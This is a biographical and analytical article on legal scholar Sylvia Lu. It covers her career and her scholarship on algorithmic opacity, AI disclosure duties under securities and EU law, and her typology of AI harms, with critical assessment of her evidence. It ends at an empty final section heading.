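# Sylvia Lu: Legal Scholar of AI Harms, Privacy and Regulation

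## Education, appointments and teaching

Sylvia Lu is a legal scholar who studies how the law should respond to harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially harm that is hard to see and grows through repetition. Since August 2025 she has been an assistant professor at American University Washington College of Law, in Washington, DC. She writes and teaches on data privacy, AI regulation and torts (civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury). Much of her work compares American rules with those of the European Union and Asian countries.

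Sylvia Lu's recent projects are about how legal systems can and should deal with harms to civil rights and social interests when the AI behind them is opaque, according to her American University faculty profile, *Sylvia Lu*. Lu uses "algorithmic opacity" to mean a lack of transparency in how an AI system works, what it does and how its owner governs it, so even a simple program can be opaque if the company that runs it withholds that information. She calls the damage AI systems do to civil rights and democratic values "AI harm". The term for the same subject is "algorithmic harms" in a biography from her previous post, in LLRX's *Author archives*. In 2024 Lu used both terms, "algorithmic harms" in the titles of her talks and "AI harm" in the headline of a November article for general readers.

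### Taiwan and Berkeley

Lu first studied law and business in Taiwan. According to her *CV* (2026), she took a B.A. and a B.B.A. at National Taiwan University of Science and Technology in 2013, along with a certificate in the law of science and technology. She then held a temporary post at the Copyright Office of the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office from 2013 to 2014. From 2014 to 2017 she studied for a Master of Laws at National Tsing Hua University. The degree required a thesis, and she treats it as equivalent to the J.D., the standard American law degree.

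Lu then studied for a doctorate in business at National Chengchi University from 2017 to 2019. She completed 24 credits, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), and left without writing the dissertation. During these years she wrote about trade and intellectual property, in a 2018 conference paper with Sehwa Wu on dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization and a 2019 book chapter with Han-Wei Liu on China's trade pact and intellectual property rights. Her business training may have influenced her later work on AI, since her first article on the subject is about what companies ought to publish.

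That article began at the University of California, Berkeley, where Lu completed an LL.M. in 2020. An LL.M. is a master's degree, usually lasting one year, for people who already hold a law degree. The Berkeley law professor Sonia Katyal supervised her paper, "Algorithmic Opacity and Corporate Social Disclosures". Corporate social disclosures are information a company publishes about its effects on society rather than its finances. In spring 2020 Lu presented a version of the paper at the British and Irish Law Education and Technology Association's conference at Tilburg University, which had moved online because of the pandemic. An article with nearly the same title followed in 2021.

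She stayed at Berkeley for a J.S.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science), which she received in 2023. The J.S.D. is a research doctorate, the closest equivalent in law to a Ph.D., and unlike the J.D. it does not train people for legal practice. Lu's dissertation, "Artificial Intelligence Regulations and Algorithmic Governance: Comparative Perspectives", compared approaches to AI regulation across jurisdictions. Her advisers were Laurent Mayali, who chaired the group, Paul Schwartz and Chris Hoofnagle. Mayali teaches a seminar on Asian legal systems and Schwartz teaches information privacy law, so the group covered both the comparative and privacy sides of her subject. The Lloyd M. Robbins Fellowship, which came with a tuition waiver, supported her from 2020 to 2023.

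In August 2021, while a doctoral student, Lu also qualified as a Certified Information Privacy Professional in both American and European law. The certificate comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, an organization for people who handle privacy compliance in companies and public agencies. It is a professional qualification rather than an academic one, and it covers the two bodies of privacy law that she compares most often.

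Lu has kept her ties to Berkeley. She co-taught a class with Schwartz on the privacy and cybersecurity laws of China and Taiwan in September 2022, and spoke in his seminar in autumn 2023 and autumn 2024. In March 2025 she lectured on Taiwan's privacy law and AI regulation in Mayali's seminar. She also wrote an essay for a 2025 volume in his honour.

### Michigan and American University

From July 2023 to July 2025 Lu worked at Michigan's law school, where she held a fellowship and the title of visiting assistant professor. She was also a faculty affiliate of the university's Science, Technology, and Public Policy program. Fixed-term posts of this kind are a common route into American law teaching, with a light teaching load that leaves time to write before applying for permanent-track jobs. Candidates normally present one unpublished article, the job talk paper, to the faculties evaluating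 them. According to her *CV* of December 2024, Lu's was the draft of what became "Regulating AI Harms", now her best-known work.

Lu joined American University in August 2025. *Welcome Professor Sylvia Lu*, an announcement from the university's Washington College of Law, also named her the newest member of the Program on Information Justice and Intellectual Property, a research and advocacy centre within the law school. She held the same post in March 2026, when *Emergent Global Trends in Data Governance* (2026), a Fordham International Law Journal symposium in New York, listed her as a speaker.

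### Teaching

At Michigan, Lu taught one course of her own, a spring 2024 seminar titled "Artificial Intelligence Regulations: US, EU, and Asian Perspectives". The comparison matters because a student who reads only American law could easily assume that its gaps are inevitable. The European Union has a general AI statute, the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and sets duties for each level. The United States has no federal equivalent and relies on older laws and on the states, while Asian governments have taken various approaches.

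Lu teaches a broader range of courses at American University than she did at Michigan. In autumn 2025 she taught Torts, which every first-year J.D. student must take. In spring 2026 she taught Privacy and Emerging Technology, a doctrinal course (one that works through a body of rules and cases), and a seminar, "Artificial Intelligence Regulations: Comparative Perspectives", which continues her Michigan seminar under a broader title.

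Torts, a course that new professors often have to teach, is also close to her research. A person who sues in tort must normally show an injury and trace it to the defendant's conduct. Both steps become difficult when each injury is slight and the victim does not know that an AI system was involved.

Lu has also presented the same material in other people's classes, both in and outside law schools. Over two weeks in September and October 2024, she spoke on the draft of "Regulating AI Harms" in Lawrence Solum's course on law and AI at the University of Virginia, in a doctoral seminar at Michigan's School of Information, and in Nicholson Price's seminar on AI and the law at Michigan. That December, she spoke on AI, civil rights and minorities to Michigan's department of molecular, cellular and developmental biology.

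### Three articles

Lu has published her main arguments in law reviews, academic journals that law students usually edit in the United States. The students choose the articles and check the footnotes, often line by line, but most law reviews do not send manuscripts to outside experts for the peer review that is standard in the sciences. The articles are long (Lu's first two run to 61 pages each) and typically end by proposing a change to the law. Acceptance by a well-regarded review shows that its editors found the article original and well documented, but it is weaker evidence that specialists agree with it.

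Her three main articles are:

- **2021:** "Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law*, volume 23, on what companies should reveal about their AI systems.
- **2022:** "Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity", *California Law Review*, volume 110, on opacity as a problem for privacy law.
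- **January 2026:** "Regulating AI Harms", *Florida Law Review*, volume 78, which sorts AI harms into types and proposes legal duties to match.

Lu's April 2024 CV lists the second item as a Note from 2022. American law reviews use that label for shorter or student-written pieces, and Lu was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, whose law students run the *California Law Review*. Her later CVs list the same text without the label and give the year as 2023.

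The third took much longer to appear. Lu was already speaking on the subject in autumn 2023, and by April 2024 the *Florida Law Review* had accepted the article for publication in 2025. A draft, Lu's *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2024), came out in a Michigan working paper series in 2024. Her December 2024 CV lists an expected publication date of September 2025. The final version, Lu's *Regulating AI Harms* (2026), is dated 1 January 2026. The draft and the article differ in more than the title, so anyone citing the argument should check which version they have. For instance, Lu calls the duty to examine a system for harms an "algorithmic impact assessment" in the draft and an AI harm assessment in the article.

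Between November 2024 and May 2025, Lu also published three pieces in *The Conversation*, a site where academics explain their research to the public. One presented her argument about AI harm, another was about the future of technology law under the second Trump administration, and the last covered the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing sexual images, including deepfakes, without consent.

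### Talks and audiences

Law reviews rarely use outside referees, so legal articles get much of their expert criticism at workshops before publication. The main one in Lu's field is the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, where specialists discuss drafts. She presented "Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity" there in June 2022, at Northeastern University, and a draft of "Regulating AI Harms" in May 2024, at Georgetown. By her count, five workshops with peer-reviewed selection chose "Regulating AI Harms." Being chosen for discussion is real evidence of a draft's quality, but it does not certify the final text.

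Lu's talks abroad have been mainly in Asia. On 11 January 2024 she spoke on a panel at the University of Hong Kong's law faculty, at an event on protecting personal data in the age of AI. That March she addressed a forum on digital governance at National Chengchi University, where she had been a doctoral student.

On 18 November 2025, after her move to Washington, Lu spoke to the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves US state lawmakers and their staff, about agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In a post about the talk, American University Washington College of Law (2025) described a harm-based and "innovation-oriented" legislative framework for state policymakers. Lu generally proposes harm-based regulation as an alternative to the European approach of sorting systems by expected danger. Under her approach, lawmakers would build legal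 duties around defined harms and the way they accumulate. In the talk, she applied this idea to a kind of AI that had barely reached the market when she began the project. Her CV from two months later lists no publication on agentic AI, so the details of the framework are harder to assess than those of her articles.

The next day she took part in a closed roundtable on "cumulatively harmful speech", organised by University College London and the University of Notre Dame. Such speech raises a problem similar to the one she studies in AI, since a remark that does little damage once can do a great deal when thousands of people repeat it.

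Lu returned to privacy in two symposium panels in 2026. Her CV lists her on a panel about employee privacy and AI monitoring at the *American University Law Review*'s annual symposium on 6 February. JGL's *Gia Grimm to Present on Employee Privacy Rights*, a law firm's notice about another speaker, lists keystroke logging, screen surveillance and the tracking of internet use at work among that panel's topics. On 20 March Lu joined the Fordham International Law Journal symposium, on a panel about the "rights-based model" of privacy, which starts from human rights principles, and whether those principles can bring national laws closer together. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and Cristy Phillips of the New York attorney general's office were also on the panel. According to the published agenda, *Emergent Global Trends in Data Governance* (2026), the speakers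 would draw on European data protection law, including rights of access and the debate over transparency in automated decisions. Lu's January CV also lists a guest session at New York University on algorithmic opacity and the disclosure of AI harms, scheduled for 12 March.

### Two unfinished projects

In December 2024 Lu listed two works in progress. One was a paper, "The Right to Algorithmic Autonomy: Regulating Artificial Intelligent Manipulation", which she had presented in Schwartz's seminar at Berkeley in November. Its title suggests a separate legal right against AI systems that manipulate people's choices. "Regulating AI Harms" includes autonomy among its four kinds of injury, with privacy, equality and safety. The other work was a book, "Artificial Intelligence Law and Governance: Comparative Perspectives". In April its working title had mentioned American, European and Asian perspectives,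 the same comparison as in her Michigan seminar.

Neither work is among the publications on her January 2026 CV, which has no heading for work in progress. She may have put them aside or just changed the CV's format. The book's title is close enough to that of her doctoral dissertation to suggest that she meant to turn the dissertation into the book.

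## Hidden algorithms and what companies should disclose

Lu's three main articles start from the problem that people outside a company rarely know what its AI systems do, so they cannot object when a system harms them. She attributes this algorithmic opacity to technical complexity, trade secrecy and internal governance that outsiders cannot see.

### Three sources of opacity

Technical complexity hides how a system gets from its data to its result. A machine-learning system finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In deep learning, training adjusts many layers of numbers together, and no single number corresponds to a reason a person could read. Customers, regulators and shareholders are least able to follow the process, but even developers often cannot fully explain it. Companies have little reason to try harder to explain it. Lu (2022) pointed out in *Data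 Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* that they can offer technical descriptions and leave out the practices they want to keep quiet. Lu also describes these systems as changing constantly while they run. Some do, but many companies leave a model fixed between updates, and outsiders can at least test a fixed model repeatedly.

Trade secrecy hides source code, training data and the commercial uses of a system. Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Almost anything about an AI system might fit this definition. The law is meant to keep such information from competitors, but a claim of secrecy also keeps it from researchers, regulators and the people the system is used to judge.

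Such claims are also hard to disprove. In the 2024 draft of "Regulating AI Harms", Lu draws on work by Sonia Katyal to argue that a court cannot tell whether a system qualifies as a trade secret until the company discloses critical parts of it, such as the source code, and that this disclosure may destroy the confidentiality the law protects. Companies can therefore claim secrecy for information that would not qualify. Judges can partly avoid this problem by inspecting code privately and ordering the parties to keep it confidential, but that requires a lawsuit, and people who do not know that a system harmed them seldom bring one.

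The third source is invisible governance. Customers, shareholders and communities cannot see which risks a company has found, who is responsible for them or how much it spends on fixing them, and regulators may see this only after opening an investigation. Companies rarely volunteer the information, because reporting costs money, invites questions and can damage their reputation. Lawmakers could probably remove this source most easily, since a company already has much of the information and can put it in ordinary words. Lu accepts that disclosure cannot eliminate technical complexity.

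### The 2021 proposal: securities law

Lu's first proposal was to use securities law, the rules for companies that raise money from public investors. In *Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure*, Lu (2021) blamed opacity on a gap in American disclosure rules. She argued that machine learning has spread through finance, medicine and transport, and that intellectual property law encourages companies to keep these systems secret. Secrecy may give companies a competitive advantage while the public bears the damage to privacy, equality and safety. Investors can also lose money when a hidden problem becomes a scandal.

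Securities law already requires companies to regularly disclose information they might prefer to keep private, even if no victim has sued. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs this system. Lu proposed adding AI to it as a form of corporate social disclosure. Companies would report on the technical traits of their machine-learning systems, the dangers the systems pose and how they are governed. The reports would serve investors and also "stakeholders", among whom Lu includes consumers, employees and communities.

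She wanted reports that non-specialists could understand and that included only what was necessary. She also suggested limited disclosure to the public and full disclosure, including source code, to a regulator when it needed to investigate.

Lu's title shares the phrase "private accountability" with her supervisor Katyal's 2019 article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Katyal argued that civil rights law should rely on private industry, as well as the state, to make AI accountable. She recommended codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Lu adopts Katyal's focus on companies and suspicion of trade secrecy, and later her interest in whistleblowers. The main difference is that Lu relies on compulsory public reporting, so her approach requires more from the state.

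The 2021 approach is limited because American securities law centres on what matters to investors. A company might not have to report an AI harm that costs it nothing, and many privately held companies would not have to report at all. The idea is still under discussion, though. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) looked to cybersecurity reporting for lessons on which AI risks and incidents companies should disclose.

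### The 2022 article: privacy as a human right

In her next article, Lu turned to Europe, where privacy and data protection are fundamental rights. A company that processes personal data without a legal basis can violate those rights even if nobody loses money. Processing can also lead to injuries beyond the violation itself. Companies combine scattered data into a profile and infer things the person never revealed, such as political views. They use the results to decide what that person sees or whether they get a job, and people cannot contest a profile they do not know about.

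In one of Lu's examples, an AI system may attribute a man's heart attack symptoms to heart disease but give a woman with the same symptoms a psychiatric diagnosis, because most data on heart disease came from men. The woman has no way of learning about the gap in the data. Many of Lu's other examples come from press reports of scandals, which show that hidden practices exist but not how common they are.

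Lu then tested the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, using Google's privacy disclosures as a case study. She found four weaknesses:

- **Consent.** Companies often rely on consent, which they obtain through privacy notices. In a European Commission survey that Lu cites, around 60% of Europeans read privacy policies but only 13% read them in full. Careful readers learn little anyway, because the notices need not describe the risks of AI. Google's policy gave the improvement of its services as a purpose, which could cover almost any use of data.
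- **Automated decisions.** Article 22 restricts decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can add an employee to the process and claim that the article does not apply. Most targeted advertising falls outside it, and there are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.
- **Explanations.** The specific duty to explain automated decisions applies only to those under Article 22. Companies give the explanation in advance and need not report later on whether the system proved biased or manipulative.
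- **Design.** Companies must build data protection into their products, but the standard is so vague that they can adopt weak measures and still claim to comply.

Part of this analysis is now out of date. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the same court ruled that a company that claims the explanation of a score is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. The second ruling offers one way around the trade-secret problem, at least in Europe.

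Lu proposed adding AI reporting to the EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which required large companies of public interest with more than 500 employees to report on social matters, including respect for human rights. She argued that data protection belongs under that heading. The directive also suited her purpose better than SEC rules because it covered effects on society as well as on a company's finances.

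Under her plan, large developers of AI services would report on five topics:

- where AI fits in the business model, and what data it uses
- the company's policies, including the role of the board and the resources assigned
- the results of those policies, including lawsuits
- the main risks, and how the company manages them
- performance indicators that outsiders can compare across companies.

According to Lu, Google's 2021 report under the directive listed no data privacy issue among its principal risks and gave no indicators for AI. Lu proposed at least 11 indicators, such as the proportion of decisions a company automates and the time it takes to respond to privacy incidents. Most measure activity or effort, and none measures how often a system is wrong or whether it is wrong more often for some groups, which is what someone worried about discrimination would most want to know.

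The reports would be compulsory, annual, audited and online. In a March 2022 post for Duke University's FinReg Blog, *Why the GDPR May Fail to Protect Individuals from Privacy Risks*, Lu admitted that the disclosures involve high costs and radical changes in how businesses are organised, but she argued that secrecy leads to fines and lost trust. The EU has since replaced the directive with a new law on sustainability reporting, so her plan would now need a different legal basis.

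### Disclosure in "Regulating AI Harms"

"Regulating AI Harms" proposes disclosure as one of three remedies, alongside AI harm assessments and individual rights to accept or refuse certain uses of AI. Lu calls this remedy "AI harm disclosure duties" in the working paper's revised abstract. The 2024 draft gives these duties three functions, each for a different audience.

The first is to alert people that AI is in use or that a system may cause significant harm. Lu's examples include a health warning for children and their parents about social media algorithms, and a label on AI-generated content.

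The second is to help individuals decide whether to take part. Before using a system on someone, a company would explain what it plans to do, how it will use that person's data and what harm could follow, including harm that builds up over time. On request, it would also explain the system's logic and key parameters, and how to opt out or complain.

The third is public oversight. Companies would publish a summary of their AI harm assessment before and after introducing a system. The summary would cover the effects on individuals, particular groups and society, and would help people discuss how to reduce the harm. Lu borrows here from Japan, where investors and other stakeholders have pressed companies for more non-financial information.

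The biggest change from 2021 is whom the disclosures are for. Lu first wrote for a disclosure system built around investors, while the later duties start with the people an AI system affects. What companies would report has also narrowed from their overall use of AI to the harms of particular applications. Disclosure now depends on the other two remedies, because the assessment produces the information and the individual rights let people act on it. Whistleblower protection, half of the 2022 proposal, is not among the draft's three remedies.

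### An illustration: a lender's credit-scoring model

The following example is invented, and it combines the 2022 proposal with the 2024 draft. A large online lender uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans. By the lender's own estimate, the model wrongly refuses 6 in 100 applicants who would have repaid, but 15 in 100 among recent immigrants. Under Lu's scheme, the lender would have to provide:

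- **To every applicant, before scoring:** a notice that AI will assess the application, what data it will use, the higher risk of wrongful refusal for recent immigrants, and how to opt out. The notice would also warn that refusals can add up if other lenders use similar models.
- **To applicants who ask:** the main factors behind the score, the possible outcomes and how to complain.
- **To the public:** a summary of the AI harm assessment, including the gap between groups, what the lender did about it and whether the gap shrank.
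- **In the annual report:** the share of loan decisions it automates, the share of staff involved in them, and any related lawsuits.
- **To a regulator, if an investigation requires it:** the source code and training data.

American lenders must already give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Lu's proposal would add a warning beforehand and figures for whole groups, which applicants could not work out from a refusal letter.

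### Flattery, gaming and unread notices

Companies may publish only what flatters them. Lu raised this problem in 2022 and proposed whistleblower protection as a remedy. A 2019 EU directive protects employees who report breaches of the law internally, to the authorities or, in some circumstances, to the public, even if they reveal trade secrets. Her main example is Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who gave internal documents to the media in 2021. But whistleblowers can expose only what someone at the company knows. If the lender never compares its error rates for different groups, its employees have no comparison to leak. The later proposal is stronger on this point because a compulsory AI harm assessment would require the company to look for harms.

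Disclosure may also help people game a system, for instance by changing their behaviour to get a loan they cannot repay. Lu's limits on public disclosure offer some protection, but she discusses them mainly as a safeguard against competitors. Cofone and Strandburg address gaming more fully in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is supposed to measure, people can change the relevant characteristic, the change is worth making, and it improves their result without making them better qualified. An applicant who pays off debts after reading the lender's criteria has become a better borrower, so that is not gaming. Disclosing the lender's choice of training data creates no serious risk either, because applicants cannot change it.

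Cofone and Strandburg treat companies and public bodies that use such systems as agents of the public, who may use secrecy to serve themselves. Their test for when secrecy should yield starts with the pattern of errors. A lender loses money on a bad loan but may lose little by refusing a good borrower, so a model that wrongly refuses far more people than it wrongly approves may serve the lender at the public's expense. Such lopsided errors, or strong disparities between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the lender would have to justify its secrecy. Publishing error rates doesn't reveal trade secrets or help people cheat the system. The test would fill the gap in Lu's 2022 indicators and give regulators a clearer trigger than her standard of "minimum necessary" disclosure.

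The objection that readers will ignore the information is harder to answer, and Lu's own figures on privacy policies support it. American securities law has the same problem. SEC chairman Paul Atkins questioned in February 2026 whether companies' risk factor disclosures still serve their purpose, according to Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole (2026), in *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*. Regulators once expected these disclosures to take up two or three pages, but they are now among the longest sections of a typical annual report. Lu wants short disclosures for this reason, but it would be hard to cover five topics and at least 11 indicators briefly.

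In the 2024 draft, Lu concedes that some people will not read every notice carefully, and that others will accept a system biased against a group they do not belong to. She replies that disclosure still helps the people who do care, and that companies will adapt their products to them. That seems optimistic for notices to individuals, since losing a few attentive applicants would do a lender little harm. The published summaries need far fewer readers, because one journalist or regulator comparing two lenders' figures could be enough to start an inquiry.

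## What counts as an AI harm

A duty to disclose or assess AI harms is only as clear as its definition of harm. In the 2024 draft of "Regulating AI Harms", Lu identifies four primary harms (to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety) and two factors that aggravate them. The definitions and examples below come from that draft. Lu's revised abstract keeps all six categories and mainly changes the wording.

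The draft defines harm as anything that leaves an interest worse off than it would otherwise have been. The interest can be money, health, dignity or freedom of choice, so a person can be harmed without physical injury or financial loss.

### Ubiquity, intangibility and aggregation

Lu argues that three features make AI harms hard to regulate. The first is ubiquity. People choose to use some AI products, but they can't easily avoid systems that others have chosen, such as a lender's credit model or face recognition in a shop or an airport.

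The second is intangibility. Many AI harms cause no immediate injury or financial loss. When a camera scans someone's face, the person feels nothing and may not learn that a company kept the data until a thief uses it. American courts have not consistently accepted the risk of a future privacy harm as an injury.

The third is aggregation, through which minor harms become serious. One system may repeat the same small harm, as when a social media feed keeps a user online slightly longer every day. Several companies may each collect a little data, which a broker then combines into a detailed profile. A practice may also do little harm to each person but affect millions.

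These features make it hard to prove who caused what. In one of Lu's examples, a job applicant loses an interview because of a health prediction drawn from social media posts, and can hardly trace the refusal to those posts. The law professor Margot Kaminski similarly writes in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, that litigants struggle to show causation, and that some harms are still only risks.

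### Individuals, groups and society

The individuals in Lu's scheme include customers and people who never chose to use AI, such as a passer-by on camera or a student whose university application is assessed by an algorithm.

Some groups are made up of friends and relatives, and one member's posts can reveal information about the others. Software can create other groups by sorting strangers by their behaviour and inferring that they have something in common. Lu's example is the data broker MedBase200, which had categories for AIDS patients and victims of sexual violence. Still other groups share a background, such as race or income, and a biased system may treat all their members worse.

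Lu describes the harm to society as the sum of individual and group harms, but her best example includes harm beyond that sum. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. If constant tracking leads people to expect less privacy, courts may protect less of it, even for people no company has tracked. Lu concedes that this concern applies mainly to people who know about the tracking. That fits poorly with her view that most people are unaware of it, although she adds that corporate scandals have made the public more aware.

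### The four primary harms

**Privacy.** Lu counts both collecting personal data and using AI to generate new data about a person as privacy harms. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, copied billions of photos from the internet and used them to identify people, who can't change their faces as they could a stolen password. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a lawsuit against the company under Illinois's biometric privacy act and other state laws led to a $50 million settlement. Existing law can therefore address some intangible harms, at least where a legislature has passed a statute that covers them.

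**Autonomy** is the freedom to make choices without undue interference. AI can undermine it through deception, pressure, or content aimed at a person's particular weaknesses. Lu borrows the term "hypernudge" from the legal scholar Karen Yeung for systems that keep adjusting the options a person sees, using data about what has influenced that person before. The user can still choose, but from a selection that serves the company. Lu also counts YouTube's repeated advertisements as a harm to autonomy, because she says they continue until users agree to subscribe. Viewers can see what those advertisements are for, so they look more like ordinary sales pressure. Her main test is whether the tailoring serves the business rather than the user, which would also count a great deal of harmless advertising as harmful.

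An AI system can harm equality by working worse for some people, spreading prejudice through what it generates, or making discriminatory decisions. Average accuracy can hide the first problem. Lu points out that a face recognition system could identify 85% of its users correctly and still fail for every Black user.

Lu's best-known example is a health-risk score that rated Black patients as lower risk than they were. She blames this partly on data that under-represented them. But in the study she cites, published in *Science* in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the error arose because the algorithm used future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have fixed that. Lu also overstates the score's effect when she says it denied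 Black patients medical treatment, because it was used to help select patients for extra-care programmes.

**Safety** covers physical health, mental health and security. Lu's main example is the social media feed built for prolonged use, with personalised content, autoplay and endless scrolling. She argues that each feature does little harm alone and that their combined effect on health went unnoticed until many teenagers were ill. She also includes the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona. That death was immediate and public, so it has little in common with the hidden, gradual harms the typology is meant to explain.

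### How small harms grow

Algorithmic opacity stops people from finding a harm, and accountability paucity means nobody has to correct it. Lu treats both as procedural problems that make the primary harms worse. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects ten applicants a day. About 300 people lose a chance at a job if the company finds the fault within a month, but nearly 11,000 do if it takes three years.

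Accountability paucity has an internal and an external side. Inside a company, one team may collect the data, another train the model and a third design the product, sometimes in different countries, and often no manager is responsible for harm across the whole project. Externally, Lu wrote in 2024 that a company developing a chatbot had no duty to monitor such harms, adopt an AI policy or assess the system's impact. Her claim that most firms lack this kind of governance is plausible, but she supports it mainly with an article in *Harvard Business Review*, not a survey of firms.

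The external side is the lack of legal duties and remedies. Victims have few court decisions on AI to rely on. Privacy laws often cover the data a company collects from a person but not what its software infers from that data. Privacy notices do little to fill the gap, for the reasons Lu gave in 2022.

The two factors reinforce each other. Outsiders who can't see a harm won't demand a duty to fix it, and a company without that duty has little reason to look for harms.

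### The cancer-prediction example

Lu uses a hypothetical medical system to show how one application can cause all four harms. The system detects cancerous cells and estimates a patient's chance of survival, which could be very useful. The trouble starts when someone passes the prediction to third parties:

1. The transfer exposes sensitive health data, which harms the patient's privacy.
2. The recipients use the prediction, which may be wrong, in automated decisions. These may discriminate against the patient, which harms equality.
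3. Companies use AI to push the patient towards excessive supplements or unproven preventive treatments, which undermines autonomy.
4. The patient spends money unnecessarily and makes misguided health decisions, which harms safety.

The patient may not detect any of this. Unlike the social media feed, which aggregates harm by repeating it, this chain aggregates harms that each make the next possible, so stopping the first transfer could prevent the rest. The chain would occur even if the medical system were perfectly accurate. A regulator who tested only the software would miss the problem, because the later harms depend on what other organisations do with the result.

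### What Lu leaves out

The typology excludes copyright infringement, unfair competition and job loss. Lu considers these "role-specific" because they affect people as authors, competitors or workers, while she is interested in civil rights that everyone has. She also leaves out environmental damage. She accepts that copyright, job loss and the environment need legal attention, but through other channels.

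The distinction is weakest for jobs. Most adults depend on work, and several of her equality cases involve people who lose job opportunities because of a biased algorithm. But her scheme does not count it as an AI harm when an AI system replaces an employee. Curl and Rozenshtein do include job automation, and note that AI coding agents have gone from completing lines of code to writing software with little human oversight.

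Lu also excludes what she calls highly speculative harms from artificial general intelligence, including existential risks. She describes artificial general intelligence as a theoretical kind of AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. She called these harms speculative in 2024, and that reason for excluding them could weaken as the technology changes. A more durable reason is that her typology is meant to explain harms that seem minor and build up unnoticed. A sudden catastrophe would need a different analysis, however likely it was.

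### Other ways to classify AI harms

*Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) contains the legal taxonomy closest to Lu's. Rebecca Slaughter was then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. The taxonomy has three design flaws (faulty inputs, faulty conclusions and inadequate testing) and three systemic harms (discrimination through proxies, surveillance capitalism and reduced competition). A proxy is a neutral-looking characteristic, such as a postcode, that can stand in for race.

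Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm learned from the résumés of a mostly male applicant pool and marked women down. Slaughter and colleagues classify this as a faulty input, while Lu's typology would treat it as a harm to equality. The first classification helps engineers find the cause, and a court could use the second to identify what the applicants lost. The two schemes can be used together, since one harm may have several technical causes.

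Lu owes more to Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove's 2022 article "Privacy Harms". They had already defined harm broadly and argued that small privacy harms become much more serious when different actors repeat them. Lu says AI harms extend beyond privacy to interests such as equality and safety, but Citron and Solove also count physical injury, discrimination and loss of autonomy among the harms that privacy violations cause. Her more distinctive contribution is to apply the idea of accumulation to AI generally and to explain it through opacity and a lack of accountability.

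Curl and Rozenshtein use six categories of harm, which they describe as illustrative: misinformation, bias, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. They leave out copyright and environmental damage because they are concerned with harm from using AI rather than building it. One of their examples is personalised pricing, where a shop uses customer data to charge some people more. This may harm privacy and equality, but the most obvious loss is money, and Lu has no category for that. The patient's wasted money in her cancer example has no clear place in her scheme either.

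### Overlap, measurement and proof

Lu accepts that her categories overlap and argues that lawmakers can still evaluate each interest separately. This approach works for spotting problems but is less helpful for measuring them, because an addictive feed could count as both manipulation and a threat to health. An assessor would need a rule against counting the same damage twice.

Lu's definition of equality, treating people without bias or favouritism, does not specify which measure of fairness to use. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, and many are incompatible. For example, a lender might be able to equalise its rate of wrongful refusals across groups only by making its scores less comparable between them. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that restricting a biased system may return decisions to biased people. Since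 Lu defines harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened, an assessor should compare the system's record with that of the people who would otherwise decide.

Lu admits that aggregation is even harder to measure and offers no unit or threshold. A single formula is unlikely to work, because harms build up in different ways. Counting is enough for wrongful rejections, but lost sleep may do little damage up to a point and a lot beyond it. Data becomes more revealing when combined, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten pieces of information to 4,950 with a hundred. Small benefits add up too, so a fair assessment would have to include the time and money a system saves.

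The evidence for Lu's largest causal claims is mixed. She writes that teenage psychiatric disorders are "said to be correlated" with social media algorithms, but elsewhere says that AI harms have contributed to widespread mental illness. Her sources include a magazine article, allegations in lawsuits and a newspaper opinion piece by the US Surgeon General. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Some teenagers may still suffer serious harm. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online, and studies of total screen time cannot isolate the effect of a recommendation algorithm.

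Her political examples are weaker. She supports her claim that AI harms contributed to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 with an opinion article. For her account of how machine learning targeted swing voters in the 2016 presidential election, she cites an article on news manipulation in South Korea. Evidence that a campaign targeted voters also doesn't show that it changed their votes.

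How much proof is needed depends on the legal duty. Before awarding damages, a court must decide whether the system caused the person's injury. Lavi (2024), in *Targeting Children*, treats that causal link as a problem for holding platforms liable for recommendations to children. A duty to investigate possible harm can rest on weaker evidence, because the investigation is partly meant to produce better evidence.

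### The public essay and the article's reception

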